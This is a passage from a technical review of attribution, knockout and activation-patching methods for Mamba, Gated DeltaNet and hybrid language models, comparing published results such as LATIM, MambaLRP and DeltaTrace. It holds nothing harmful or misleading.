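| Masking order and scoring method | Mamba, SSM only | Mamba, whole block | Transformer |
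|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first (lower is better): raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Highest first: rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Highest first: attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest first (higher is better): raw attention | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Lowest first: rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Lowest first: attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

With the SSM-only matrix, Mamba did better than the transformer in two of the three highest-first tests and worse in all three lowest-first tests. Ali and colleagues suggest that Vision Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they warn against using such scores to rank architectures. Comparing the two Mamba columns avoids this problem because both use the same model, and the whole-block matrix does better in every row.

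Wolf and colleagues also removed parts of the formula and measured how well the scores separated objects from their background. The full formula classified 79.6 per cent of pixels correctly. Accuracy was 79.3 per cent without the activation, 75.1 without the gate and 70.0 without the convolution. The SSM alone reached 72.4 per cent, so including the gate without the convolution can be worse than omitting both.

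There is less evidence for language. Ali and colleagues tested a 130-million-parameter Mamba on film reviews and found its attribution scores about as good as those for BERT, an older transformer, though the two models' outputs are on different scales. Wolf and colleagues tested Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions. One test started from a blank prompt and restored the highest-scoring tokens first. Switching from the SSM-only matrix to the whole-block matrix raised the result from 0.915 to 0.934 for the smaller model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the larger. The other test deleted the lowest-scoring tokens first and measured the change in the model's output, which should be small. The same switch reduced that change from 1.765 to 1.588 for the smaller model and from 1.239 to 1.082 for the larger. Both tests used attribution scores,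 so they do not evaluate the matrix separately from the gradients.

In a more practical test, Wolf and colleagues used the scores to add explanations to the worked examples in a prompt. On Snarks, a sarcasm task, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 44.5 to 56.2 per cent. The SSM-only matrix already raised it to 53.1 per cent, so the better formula added only 3.1 percentage points.

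### One score for each pair of tokens

A 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 has 48 layers with 2,048 channels each, and every channel has its own implicit attention matrix, so each prompt produces almost 100,000 matrices. Averaging them lets positive and negative weights cancel and ignores the size of the values the weights multiply. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) instead computes the whole vector that token $s$ contributes to the block's output at token $t$, then reduces it to a single score.

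The difficulty is the activation after the convolution. The convolution adds up contributions from four tokens, but applying SiLU to a sum does not give the same result as applying it to each part. For example, $\text{SiLU}(2)+\text{SiLU}(-2)$ is about 1.52, while $\text{SiLU}(0)$ is 0. LATIM accepts this error and applies SiLU to each token's share separately. If $\phi_{r\leftarrow s}$ is the result for token $s$'s share of the convolution at position $r$, the contribution is

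$$T_t(x_s) = W_o\Big(g_t \odot \sum_{r=s}^{s+3} M_{t,r}\,\phi_{r\leftarrow s}\Big),$$

where $g_t$ is the output gate, $W_o$ is the output projection and $M_{t,r}$ acts on each channel separately. (When $r=t$, it also includes a direct connection from the SSM's input to its output.) For Mamba-2, LATIM treats the normalisation after the gate as a fixed scaling.

The simplest score is the length of $T_t(x_s)$. A variant called ALTI measures how much closer this vector is to the block's full output than a vector of zeros. ALTI-Logit measures the vector's effect on the score of the predicted token and sums this effect over the layers.

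Pitorro and Treviso tested LATIM on small models they had trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token should draw on the matching token in the original, so the correct matrix has a diagonal line. They compared the scores with this pattern using average precision, which is 1 when all the correct pairs rank above all the others. On Mamba-2, the SSM-only matrix reached 0.49 and LATIM with vector length reached 0.86. On Mamba-1, the difference was much smaller: the SSM-only matrix reached 0.36 and LATIM with vector length reached 0.41, though ALTI reached 0.47. The diagonal shows which tokens the task requires, but a model could still pass the information through other positions on the way.

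They also fine-tuned Mamba models for translation and checked whether the scores link each translated word to its source. On German-to-English text with reference alignments, the SSM-only matrix had error rates of 0.84 to 0.85, against 0.44 to 0.52 for LATIM with vector length. These figures are for each method's best layer, which a user could not identify without reference alignments. MambaLRP, which computes relevance scores for Mamba-1, and ALTI-Logit both combine all layers. On the two model sizes, MambaLRP had error rates of 0.50 and 0.47, and ALTI-Logit had 0.68 and 0.69.

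Pitorro and Treviso compared LATIM with the matrices of Ali and colleagues but not with the whole-block formula. Some of LATIM's advantage may therefore come from including the convolution and the gate, which the whole-block formula also includes.

In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the error from splitting the activation grew with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When Pitorro and Treviso removed the activation and continued training, the error fell to zero, while translation quality and alignment error hardly changed. Fixing the sigmoid factor, as Wolf and colleagues do, would also make the shares add up exactly, without retraining.

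LATIM can suggest why a model fails. In one prompt, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 returned the wrong number for the key "itchy-obligation", and its LATIM scores were not consistently concentrated on that key. In a task that required finding the most frequent words in a passage, the weights on repeated words decreased over time. Pitorro and Treviso think this may explain why the models count poorly, but they did not test the explanation by changing the weights.

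### Limits of the matrix

In a softmax attention matrix, a weight of 0.45 means that a token supplies 45 per cent of the weighted average. Implicit weights generally cannot be read as shares. They need not sum to 1 (the last row of the three-token example sums to 2.35), and they are negative whenever the query and key point in sufficiently different directions. Ranking tokens by absolute weight ignores the direction in which each token pushes the output. This may or may not be what the user wants.

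A more serious limit is that the matrix holds the gates fixed, although they depend on the input. In the example, the second token has a weight of 0.9, but removing it from the text would lower the third output by only 0.45, from 2.35 to 1.9. This is because the second token also caused the decay of 0.5, which reduced the first token's weight from 0.9 to 0.45. The matrix doesn't attribute that reduction to the second token.

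Softmax attention has a milder form of this problem. Removing a token scales the weights of all the others within a head by the same factor, whereas in a recurrent layer it changes the weights of earlier tokens relative to later ones. In both architectures, removing a token also changes the inputs to every subsequent layer.

The delta rule, which Gated DeltaNet uses, complicates the matrix further. Unrolling its update gives

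$$M_{t,s} = \beta_s\, q_t^\top \Big[\alpha_t(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\cdots\alpha_{s+1}(I-\beta_{s+1} k_{s+1} k_{s+1}^\top)\Big] k_s .$$

Each pair of tokens in a head still has one weight, but that weight now depends on every key between them. With no decay and $\beta=1$, a second write under the same key replaces the first. A query that matches the key then gives the first token a weight of zero, whereas in Mamba-2 both tokens would have a weight of one.

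Under the delta rule, a token can also receive a nonzero weight when the query is orthogonal to its key. Suppose $k_1=(1,0)$, $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and $q_2=(0,1)$. The query is orthogonal to the first key, so the first token's weight would be zero in Mamba-2. Under the delta rule it is $-0.48$, because the update at the second token subtracts 0.6 of the first token's value along $k_2$, and the dot product of $q_2$ and $k_2$ is 0.8. A negative weight can therefore be a by-product of erasing. Pitorro and Treviso expect that LATIM could extend to DeltaNet, but they tested only Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

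### Blocking information between tokens

Knockout experiments test whether a model depends on a particular connection between tokens. In a transformer, the experimenter sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero over several layers and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. Geva and colleagues used this method in 2023 to trace how transformers complete factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject and "is owned by" expresses the relation.

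Sharma and colleagues tried to adapt the method to the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1. The convolution and its nonlinearity made it difficult to block a single pair of tokens, so they blocked everything that a token passes on to later positions. They did this in windows of ten layers, replacing the vector entering the convolution at each chosen token with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

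Sharma and colleagues applied this intervention to 700 facts. Blocking the words outside the subject in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50 per cent. Blocking the subject had its largest effects in the earliest layers, where the model combines the subject's tokens, and in layers 43 to 48 of 64, where it appears to pass information about the subject to later tokens. Blocking only the subject's last token had its largest effect around layers 20 and 21. The researchers consider this pattern similar to the transformer results. But the intervention also affects every token between the blocked one and the end of the prompt, so it cannot isolate the information that passes directly from the subject to the final token.

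Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, blocked single pairs of tokens. They rewrote the layer to compute the implicit attention matrix explicitly, then set $M_{t,s}$ to zero. In the three-token example, setting the 0.45 to zero lowers the third output from 2.35 to 1.9. The state does not change, so the first token's write could still affect a fourth token's output.

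This method does not fully solve the problem Sharma and colleagues described. The convolution acts before the matrix, so the writes of the next three tokens already contain some of token $s$'s content, and setting $M_{t,s}$ to zero leaves those writes in place. Token $s$'s effect on the decays also remains. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain the role of the convolution, but they wrongly class it with operations that do not move information between tokens. Setting an entry of the whole-block matrix $H$ to zero would also remove the path through the convolution, but it would leave the gates unchanged.

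Endy and colleagues tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 models of several sizes, along with Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mamba-1. They used 672 facts that every model in the main comparison completed correctly, and blocked connections to the final token in windows of nine layers.

| Connection to the final token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | Needed in late-middle layers | Needed in late-middle layers | Needed in late-middle layers |
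| From the relation | Matters in later layers | Matters in later layers | Matters most in very early layers |
| From the first token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear effect |
| From the final token itself | Strong effect in later layers | Little effect | Little effect |

All the models depended on the connection from the subject in late-middle layers, about 70 per cent of the way through the Mamba models. These layers match those that Sharma and colleagues found with their broader intervention. Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer transformer families, showed the same pattern.

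Most of the transformers also depended on the first token, whatever that token was. Endy and colleagues connect this with earlier research on softmax attention, where the weights must sum to one and heads often put much of their weight on the first token. Mamba's weights don't have to sum to one.

The two Mamba studies seem to disagree about which layers the relation words matter in. Sharma and colleagues found that they mattered in early-middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found that they mattered in later layers. The difference may come from the interventions. If the relation words first pass information to tokens in the middle of the prompt, blocking everything they pass on would hurt performance in the earlier layers, but blocking only their connection to the final token would not.

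In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the final token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, even when it had been low. In Mamba-1, blocking it in the last layer alone was enough. This rise remains unexplained. It does not show that the connection had been carrying misleading information about the fact, because the models already ranked the correct answer first for every fact in the test, and anything that made them more confident in their first choice would have had the same effect.

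The size of the window also affects the results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5 per cent of the layers in the smallest Mamba, and blocking it did much more damage there than in larger models. Smaller windows had weaker effects, but the subject still mattered in the same layers.

Endy and colleagues then grouped each layer's channels by decay rate. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third between the subject and the final token had almost the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest-decaying third did little. They conclude that the slow channels carry context. This result follows partly from the method, because a fast-decaying channel has usually lost most of what the subject wrote to it by the end of the prompt, so blocking it only zeroes a weight that is already close to zero.

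## How is a prediction traced back to input tokens through gates?

An implicit attention matrix covers one layer. To measure how much each input token contributed to a prediction, attribution methods start at the output and work backwards through every layer, dividing the model's output score among the values that produced it. Gates make this difficult because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no single correct way to divide a product between its factors. One solution is to treat most gates as constants. Another is to compare two runs of the model, so that a token's score also includes its effect on the gates.

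### Gradient times input and the conservation rule

The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. If $f$ is the score of the predicted word or class and $x_i$ is one number in a token's embedding, the relevance of that number is

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, x_i ,$$

and the token's relevance is the sum over its embedding. For $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, the relevances are 2 and 3, which add up to the output. This works for any linear function without a constant term, but not for nonlinear functions in general.

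Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score one layer at a time. The output starts with relevance equal to its own score, and each value passes its relevance down to the values that it was computed from, in proportion to their contributions. For a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

LRP is designed to conserve relevance, so that the amount entering a layer equals the amount leaving it. The token scores then add up to the model's output, apart from any share that bias terms absorb. A layer that breaks this rule inflates or shrinks some scores for reasons unrelated to the tokens' effect on the prediction.

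Gradient times input does not conserve relevance through multiplication. If $y = ab$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the slope with respect to $a$ is 2, so $a$ receives $2 \times 3 = 6$. The slope with respect to $b$ is 3, so $b$ also receives 6. The relevances add up to 12, although the output is 6, because each factor gets credit for the whole product. In Mamba, relevance grows fourfold when it passes back through two output gates in succession, but does not grow when it bypasses both along the residual stream.

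Researchers first dealt with this problem in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older recurrent design with several gates. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) gave all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate, because the gate has already set how much of the signal gets through. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which splits every internal value into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that involves anything else. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while four other methods failed to recognise "favorite" as positive. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared such methods on tiny LSTMs that subtracted one number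 in a sequence from another. The correlations between the two numbers' relevances and their values should be 1 and −1. They were 0.985 and −0.993 when the signal received all the relevance, −0.259 and −0.500 with contextual decomposition, and 0.077 and −0.289 when gate and signal shared the relevance equally.

### MambaLRP

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient times input and found that it breaks conservation in three parts of a Mamba-1 block: the activation function, the SSM and the output gate.

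The activation function is $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. Its slope has two terms, and the relevance of its input is therefore

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2 .$$

The first term is the relevance that arrived from above, and the second is an error. If $x = 2$ and the slope from above is 1, the output has a relevance of 1.76 but the input receives 2.18. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, as Wolf and colleagues do in their whole-block matrix. SiLU then multiplies its input by a fixed number, so the error disappears.

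In the SSM, the coefficients $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. The gradient therefore flows through them as well as through the content they act on, which again adds an error. MambaLRP fixes all three at their values from the forward pass, which makes the update linear. It can then divide the relevance of each state entry between the part carried over from the previous token's state and the part added by the current token.

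In the earlier three-token example, decays of 0.5 and 0.9 produced states of 1, 1.5 and 2.35. The last state consists of 1.35 retained from the previous state and 1 newly written, so the third token receives a score of 1. At the second token, one third of the state was retained and two thirds was new, so the remaining 1.35 splits into 0.45 for the first token and 0.9 for the second. These scores are the last row of the implicit attention matrix and share its main limitation, which is that the second token's score is not reduced for the decay it caused.

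The output gate multiplies the SSM's output $z_A$ by a second function of the same input, $z_B$, which causes the double counting described above. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant:

$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{constant}} .$$

The value of $y$ does not change, but the gradient passes only through the first half. Each branch therefore receives half of the relevance instead of all of it.

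Giving all the relevance to the SSM branch would also conserve it, and the equivalent rule worked best for LSTMs. In Mamba, the equal split worked better, scoring 1.978 on film reviews in the deletion test described below, against 1.577 when the gate received none. This may be because an LSTM gate is a number between 0 and 1 that mainly controls how much of the signal passes, whereas Mamba's output gate has no upper limit and may carry content of its own.

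The method is easy to implement. The user marks the chosen quantities as constants in the code, then computes gradient times input as usual, with one forward and one backward pass. With optimised GPU code, an explanation for a 130-million-parameter Mamba took about 0.03 seconds. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients over many inputs between a blank input and the real one, took 0.97 seconds.

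### Deletion tests

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text classification tasks, and used a Vision Mamba trained on photographs. As in the masking tests of the implicit attention matrix, they removed parts of the input in order of relevance and tracked the score of the predicted class. They did this once with the most relevant parts removed first and once with the least relevant removed first. The table gives the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve, so higher is better and random relevance scores give about zero. The text results are for the largest model.

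| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Sentence pairs | Emotions in tweets | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −1.53 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 4.31 | 1.22 |
| Implicit attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 3.85 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the three Mamba rules | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 5.09 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 5.64 | 4.72 |

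MambaLRP had the highest score in every column. LRP without the Mamba rules was already much better than gradient times input. This version includes a special rule for normalisation layers, so some of MambaLRP's advantage over gradient times input is unrelated to recurrence.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed their rules one at a time. Without the SSM rule, the score fell from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 0.144 on photographs. LRP with none of the three rules scored 2.55 on photographs, so correcting only some of the violations can be worse than correcting none. Removing either of the other two rules lowered the scores less, to 1.721 and 4.022 without the gate rule and to 1.943 and 4.618 without the SiLU rule.

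The ranking of methods can depend on how the experimenter removes parts of the input. In *MambaLIFT*, an unreviewed preprint, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested an alternative to MambaLRP on VMamba, another image classifier. Their method compares the input with a reference image and assigns part of the relevance to the step size and the other input-dependent coefficients. It beat MambaLRP when they replaced pixels with the average colour, but the two methods did about equally well when the replacement was a blurred version of the image.

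### Irrelevant cues

Relevance scores can help reveal when a model gives a right answer for the wrong reason. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in long stretches of filler text and prompted a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to retrieve it. In one prompt the passkey was 6300, but the text also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model correctly produced "300", the second part of the passkey. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted this as successful retrieval, but MambaLRP traced the output to the room number.

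They therefore proposed a second measure, which checks whether the two most relevant tokens lie where the passkey is. They use two because the token just before the output usually ranks first. The room-number case would be more convincing if they had also changed the room number and checked whether the answer changed, but they do not report such a test.

The same method traced one image classification partly to a watermark. In a 130-million-parameter model that predicted medical occupations from biographies, words indicating a woman made up 5.8 per cent of the five most relevant tokens for nurses, and words indicating a man made up none. The corresponding figure for gendered words in a small GPT-2 was 24 per cent, but it comes from an earlier study, so the difference may partly reflect how each study computed relevance.

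### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, do not hold the gates fixed. They run the model twice on the same stored response $y$, once with the original prompt and once with selected tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. If $F$ is the log-probability of the response, the quantity to divide among the selected tokens is

$$\Delta F = F(\text{original prompt}; y) - F(\text{masked prompt}; y) .$$

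A token with a positive score supports the response, and one with a negative score opposes it.

An ordinary gradient is the slope at a single point. DeltaTrace uses the slope between two points, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. Multiplying this slope by the input's change recovers the output's change exactly. When both factors of a product change, the basic rule is

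$$\Delta(ab) = \bar b\,\Delta a + \bar a\,\Delta b ,$$

where the bars denote averages over the two runs. If $a$ rises from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 1 to 2, the product rises by 5. The rule gives $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ to $a$ and $2 \times 1 = 2$ to $b$, so it counts nothing twice.

For Gated DeltaNet, Liang and colleagues break the state update into smaller operations:

$$T_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\,(v_t - T_t^\top k_t), \qquad S_t = T_t + k_t u_t^\top .$$

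Here $T_t$ is the state after forgetting, and $u_t$ is the correction the layer writes under key $k_t$. The backward pass starts at the output $o_t$, which the layer reads from the state $S_t$ using the query $q_t$, and sends gradients to both the query and the state. At $S_t$, it adds the gradients from later tokens. It then passes the total to the key, the value, the write gate $\beta_t$, the forget gate $\alpha_t$ and the previous state.

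Every product in this chain requires a choice of which run supplies the fixed factor. Liang and colleagues do the calculation for the whole sequence with one choice, repeat it with the runs swapped, and average the results. Softmax attention has a similar rule, so one reverse pass can cover both layer types in a hybrid model.

The three-token example shows how this differs from holding the gates fixed. Suppose that a masked token writes nothing and causes no decay.

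| Token | Score with gates fixed | Score with DeltaTrace's averaging, all tokens masked | Fall in output when only this token is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.925 | 0.85 |
| Total | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.75 |

DeltaTrace lowers the second token's score because that token caused some of the first token's content to decay. The scores divide the joint effect of masking all three tokens, so the second token's score is still not the effect of masking it alone, and the scores would change if the user masked a different set. If the user masked only the second token, DeltaTrace would give it exactly 0.45.

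### How well DeltaTrace works

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, including retrieving values from long texts, tracking variables, answering questions that combine several facts, and mathematics. On Qwen3-8B, a transformer, they compared it with six other methods, including a version of LRP for attention and FlashTrace, which traces importance through multi-token responses. DeltaTrace scored best in the main deletion test on 10 of the 13 tasks.

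On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines Gated DeltaNet and attention, they compared it only with FlashTrace. The table shows some of the results. "Evidence found" is the percentage of annotated evidence among the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens. For HotpotQA, a question-answering task, it is the percentage of examples in which the method found every supporting fact within 30 per cent of the text. The deletion score is the area under the curve when the highest-ranked tokens are deleted first, so lower is better.

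| Task | Evidence found: FlashTrace | Evidence found: DeltaTrace | Deletion score: FlashTrace | Deletion score: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve values for two keys | 52.9 | 71.9 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Retrieve values for eight keys | 10.7 | 14.6 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Retrieve two values for one key | 60.5 | 83.5 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Track variables over two steps | 67.8 | 94.2 | 0.151 | 0.110 |
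| HotpotQA | 58.3 | 95.8 | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Mathematics | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

DeltaTrace found more of the evidence than FlashTrace on all 11 tasks with annotations and had the better deletion score on 9 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace scored better on deletion in the other four, which were the three tasks that required several keys and the longest variable-tracking task.

The deletion test may favour DeltaTrace, because the test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores. The finding about annotated evidence does not have this problem, but a model may not rely on the sentences that annotators consider relevant. Liang and colleagues also did not compare DeltaTrace with MambaLRP or LATIM. They give no separate results for the Gated DeltaNet layers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on the hybrid comes from the rules for recurrent memory.

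### What token scores leave out

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how to divide it. For the product $3 \times 2 = 6$, a method can assign all 6 to the first factor, all 6 to the second, or 3 to each, and still satisfy the rule. A method can therefore conserve relevance perfectly and still misrepresent what the model relies on.

The same problem arises when a method divides relevance among parts of the model. Kakati and Puhan report separate shares for VMamba's recurrent memory, input-dependent coefficients and scan directions. These shares add up to the change in the model's output, but the effects of intervening on the parts do not add up this way. They conclude that their breakdown does not estimate the effects of interventions or establish causes.

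Token scores alone contain even less information about mechanism, because they combine every route from a token to the output. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models the linear-attention layers help build the query, while the softmax attention layers look up the answer. Token scores might show that both the question and the retrieved passage mattered, but a model that did both jobs in its attention layers could produce the same scores. To tell these models apart, researchers need to measure the effect of changing internal components, either by changing them directly or by estimating the effect from gradients, as edge attribution patching does.

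## Can activation patching locate facts, and can they be edited?

In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, activation patching points to much the same places for factual recall as it does in transformers, and a small change to one weight matrix can replace a fact. The patching results were fairly useful for choosing which layers to edit, but a poor guide to which matrix. Researchers have only recently begun to patch the recurrent state itself, mainly in hybrid models.

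### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". To find the internal values that carry this fact, Sharma and colleagues ran the model three times:

- The clean run uses the original prompt, and the experimenter saves the internal values.
- The corrupted run uses a different subject, such as Pelé, for which the model answers "soccer".
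- The patched run uses the corrupted prompt but replaces one internal value with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the computation then runs normally.

Let $p$, $p^*$ and $p^*_{\text{patch}}$ be the probabilities of "basketball" in these three runs. The indirect effect of the patched value is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{patch}} - p^*}{p - p^*} .$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not help, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean probability. If the clean probability is 0.8, the corrupted one 0.1 and the patched one 0.45, the effect is 0.5.

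Earlier experiments on transformers corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embedding. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced the subject with another one, because noise can push a model into states that natural text would not produce. The choice matters in any architecture because, as *Weight Patching* (2026) notes, patching results depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the output.

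### What to patch in a recurrent layer

A recurrent layer offers at least three different targets, all of which Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, replace in their experiments on hybrids:

- The residual vector at one token holds everything that earlier layers have added at that position.
- The layer's output at one token is what that layer alone adds to the residual vector. Patching it leaves the layer's own memory unchanged.
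- The recurrent state after one token holds whatever the layer has retained from the whole text so far. Patching it changes what the layer can read at every later token.

A state patch therefore localises information in time less sharply than the other two. For example, suppose the state is a single number, with decay factors of 0.5 at the second token and 0.9 at the third. The first two tokens, which form the subject, each add 2 to the state in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The third token adds 1 in both. The output equals the final state, which is 3.7 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. The table applies the indirect-effect formula to this output instead of a probability.

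| Token | Clean state | Corrupted state | Effect of patching the state | Effect of patching only this token's write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second subject token | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Shared third token | 3.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patching the state after the third token fully restores the output, even though the third token is the same in both prompts. The patch works because the state still contains the subject. A high score for a state patch shows that the information had arrived by that token, possibly much earlier.

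In this example, subtracting each state effect from the next gives the effect of each write, because the decays are the same in both runs. In a real model the decays depend on the text, so the difference would mix a token's write with its effect on older content. The delta rule complicates this further, since each update depends on what the state already holds. RWKV-7 can even swap two entries in its state, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a later token may rearrange the subject's information without adding any of its own.

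The nearest transformer equivalent of a state patch is prefix patching, which *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses to follow information towards the final token. It replaces the hidden vectors at one layer for all tokens up to a chosen position. This is broader than a state patch in one respect, because later layers also receive the replacement vectors at all those positions, while a state patch changes only one layer's memory of those tokens.

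Experimenters also have to decide whether to patch the short convolution's own record of the last few tokens. Kale and colleagues leave it unpatched. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) treat it as part of the recurrent memory and move it together with the state. They also warn that most public implementations silently ignore a restored state when processing several tokens at once, so an experimenter who finds no effect should first check that the patched state reached the computation.

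### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues patched residual vectors, SSM outputs, output gates and block outputs, but not the recurrent state. They used 400 facts from six relations, such as which sport a person plays and where a company has its headquarters, and ran the same experiment on the similar-sized transformer Pythia-2.8b.

Patching Mamba's residual vectors had large effects at the subject's last token in early-middle layers and at the prompt's last token in later layers. The effect in later layers is unsurprising because a clean vector there already contains most of the clean run's computation. The effect in early-middle layers is more informative and matches earlier findings in GPT models.

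They then patched the parts of the Mamba block, replacing values in ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| Patched value | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba block output | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Mamba SSM output | Little effect | Strong effect |
| Mamba output gate | Weak effect | Weaker still |
| Transformer MLP output | Strong effect | Little effect |
| Transformer attention output | Little effect | Strong effect |

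Mamba's SSM output behaves like attention in a transformer, but no part of the Mamba block behaves like a transformer's MLP, which has a strong effect at the early site but not at the late one. This is consistent with Mamba's architecture, which merges the functions of attention and the MLP into one block.

Sharma and colleagues combined two interventions to see which components pass on the early-site information. They restored the clean residual vector at one token and layer, then held one component at its corrupted values for that token. If restoring the vector has much less effect with the component held this way, the information must have passed through that component.

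At the subject's last token, blocking any of the three components greatly reduced the effect of vectors restored before about layer 27. Blocking the block output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the SSM output. At the prompt's last token, blocking the SSM output or the block output reduced the effect in layers 47 to 50. The difference between earlier and later layers was sharper than in Pythia. Up to layer 46, restored vectors had an effect at the subject's last token but almost none at the prompt's last token. After layer 46, the effect at the prompt's last token jumped to 1.

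Sharma and colleagues infer that the output projection, the matrix that maps the gated result back to the residual stream, has a critical role at the early site, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Blocking the block's output also blocks the SSM and the gate, because both reach the residual stream only through that output. They tried to correct for this by subtracting the separate effects of the SSM and the gate from the effect of the block output, which left a clear remainder at the early site. But the block multiplies the outputs of the SSM and the gate. If both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, restoring either alone gives a product of 0, while restoring both gives 1. The remainder could therefore come from the multiplication rather than the projection.

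Sharma and colleagues speculate that any model that reads text from beginning to end will recall facts at the end of the subject, because that is the first point where it can recognise the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) partly tests this with masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Patching found an early site at the subject's last token in these models too, though the peak was weaker than in ordinary left-to-right models. Reading order may therefore strengthen the pattern without being necessary for it. However, one of the diffusion models, Dream, started from the weights of a left-to-right model and could have inherited the pattern.

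### Are relations between subjects and answers linear?

Patching shows where the model holds information about the subject, but not how it gets from the subject to the answer. For some relations, a single linear map does most of the work. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the residual vector at the subject's last token in a chosen layer, and $F(\mathbf{s}, r)$ the rest of the model's computation for relation $r$. The linear approximation is

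$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J_\rho\,\mathbf{s} + b .$$

The matrix $J$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\mathbf{s}$, averaged over five example facts, and $J_\rho$ is its rank-$\rho$ approximation. The offset $b$ is the average of $F(\mathbf{s},r) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{s}}\mathbf{s}$ over the same examples, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Sharma and colleagues chose the layer, the rank and $\beta$ by grid search.

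Faithfulness is the share of facts for which the linear formula gives the correct answer when it replaces the model's own computation. It exceeded 50 per cent for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia, and was low in both models for relations with many possible answers. Because most relations did not exceed 50 per cent in either model, the result is better evidence that the two models are similar than that Mamba's factual recall is linear.

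### Editing a fact with ROME

Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$, so that $Wk \approx v$. To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", ROME needs a key $k_*$ for Macron and a value $v_*$ that produces the new answer. The key is the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token, averaged over several prompts with different text before the subject. ROME finds the value by gradient descent, while trying to limit changes to unrelated outputs.

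The edited matrix must return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise stay as close as possible to its old behaviour. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gives the solution as

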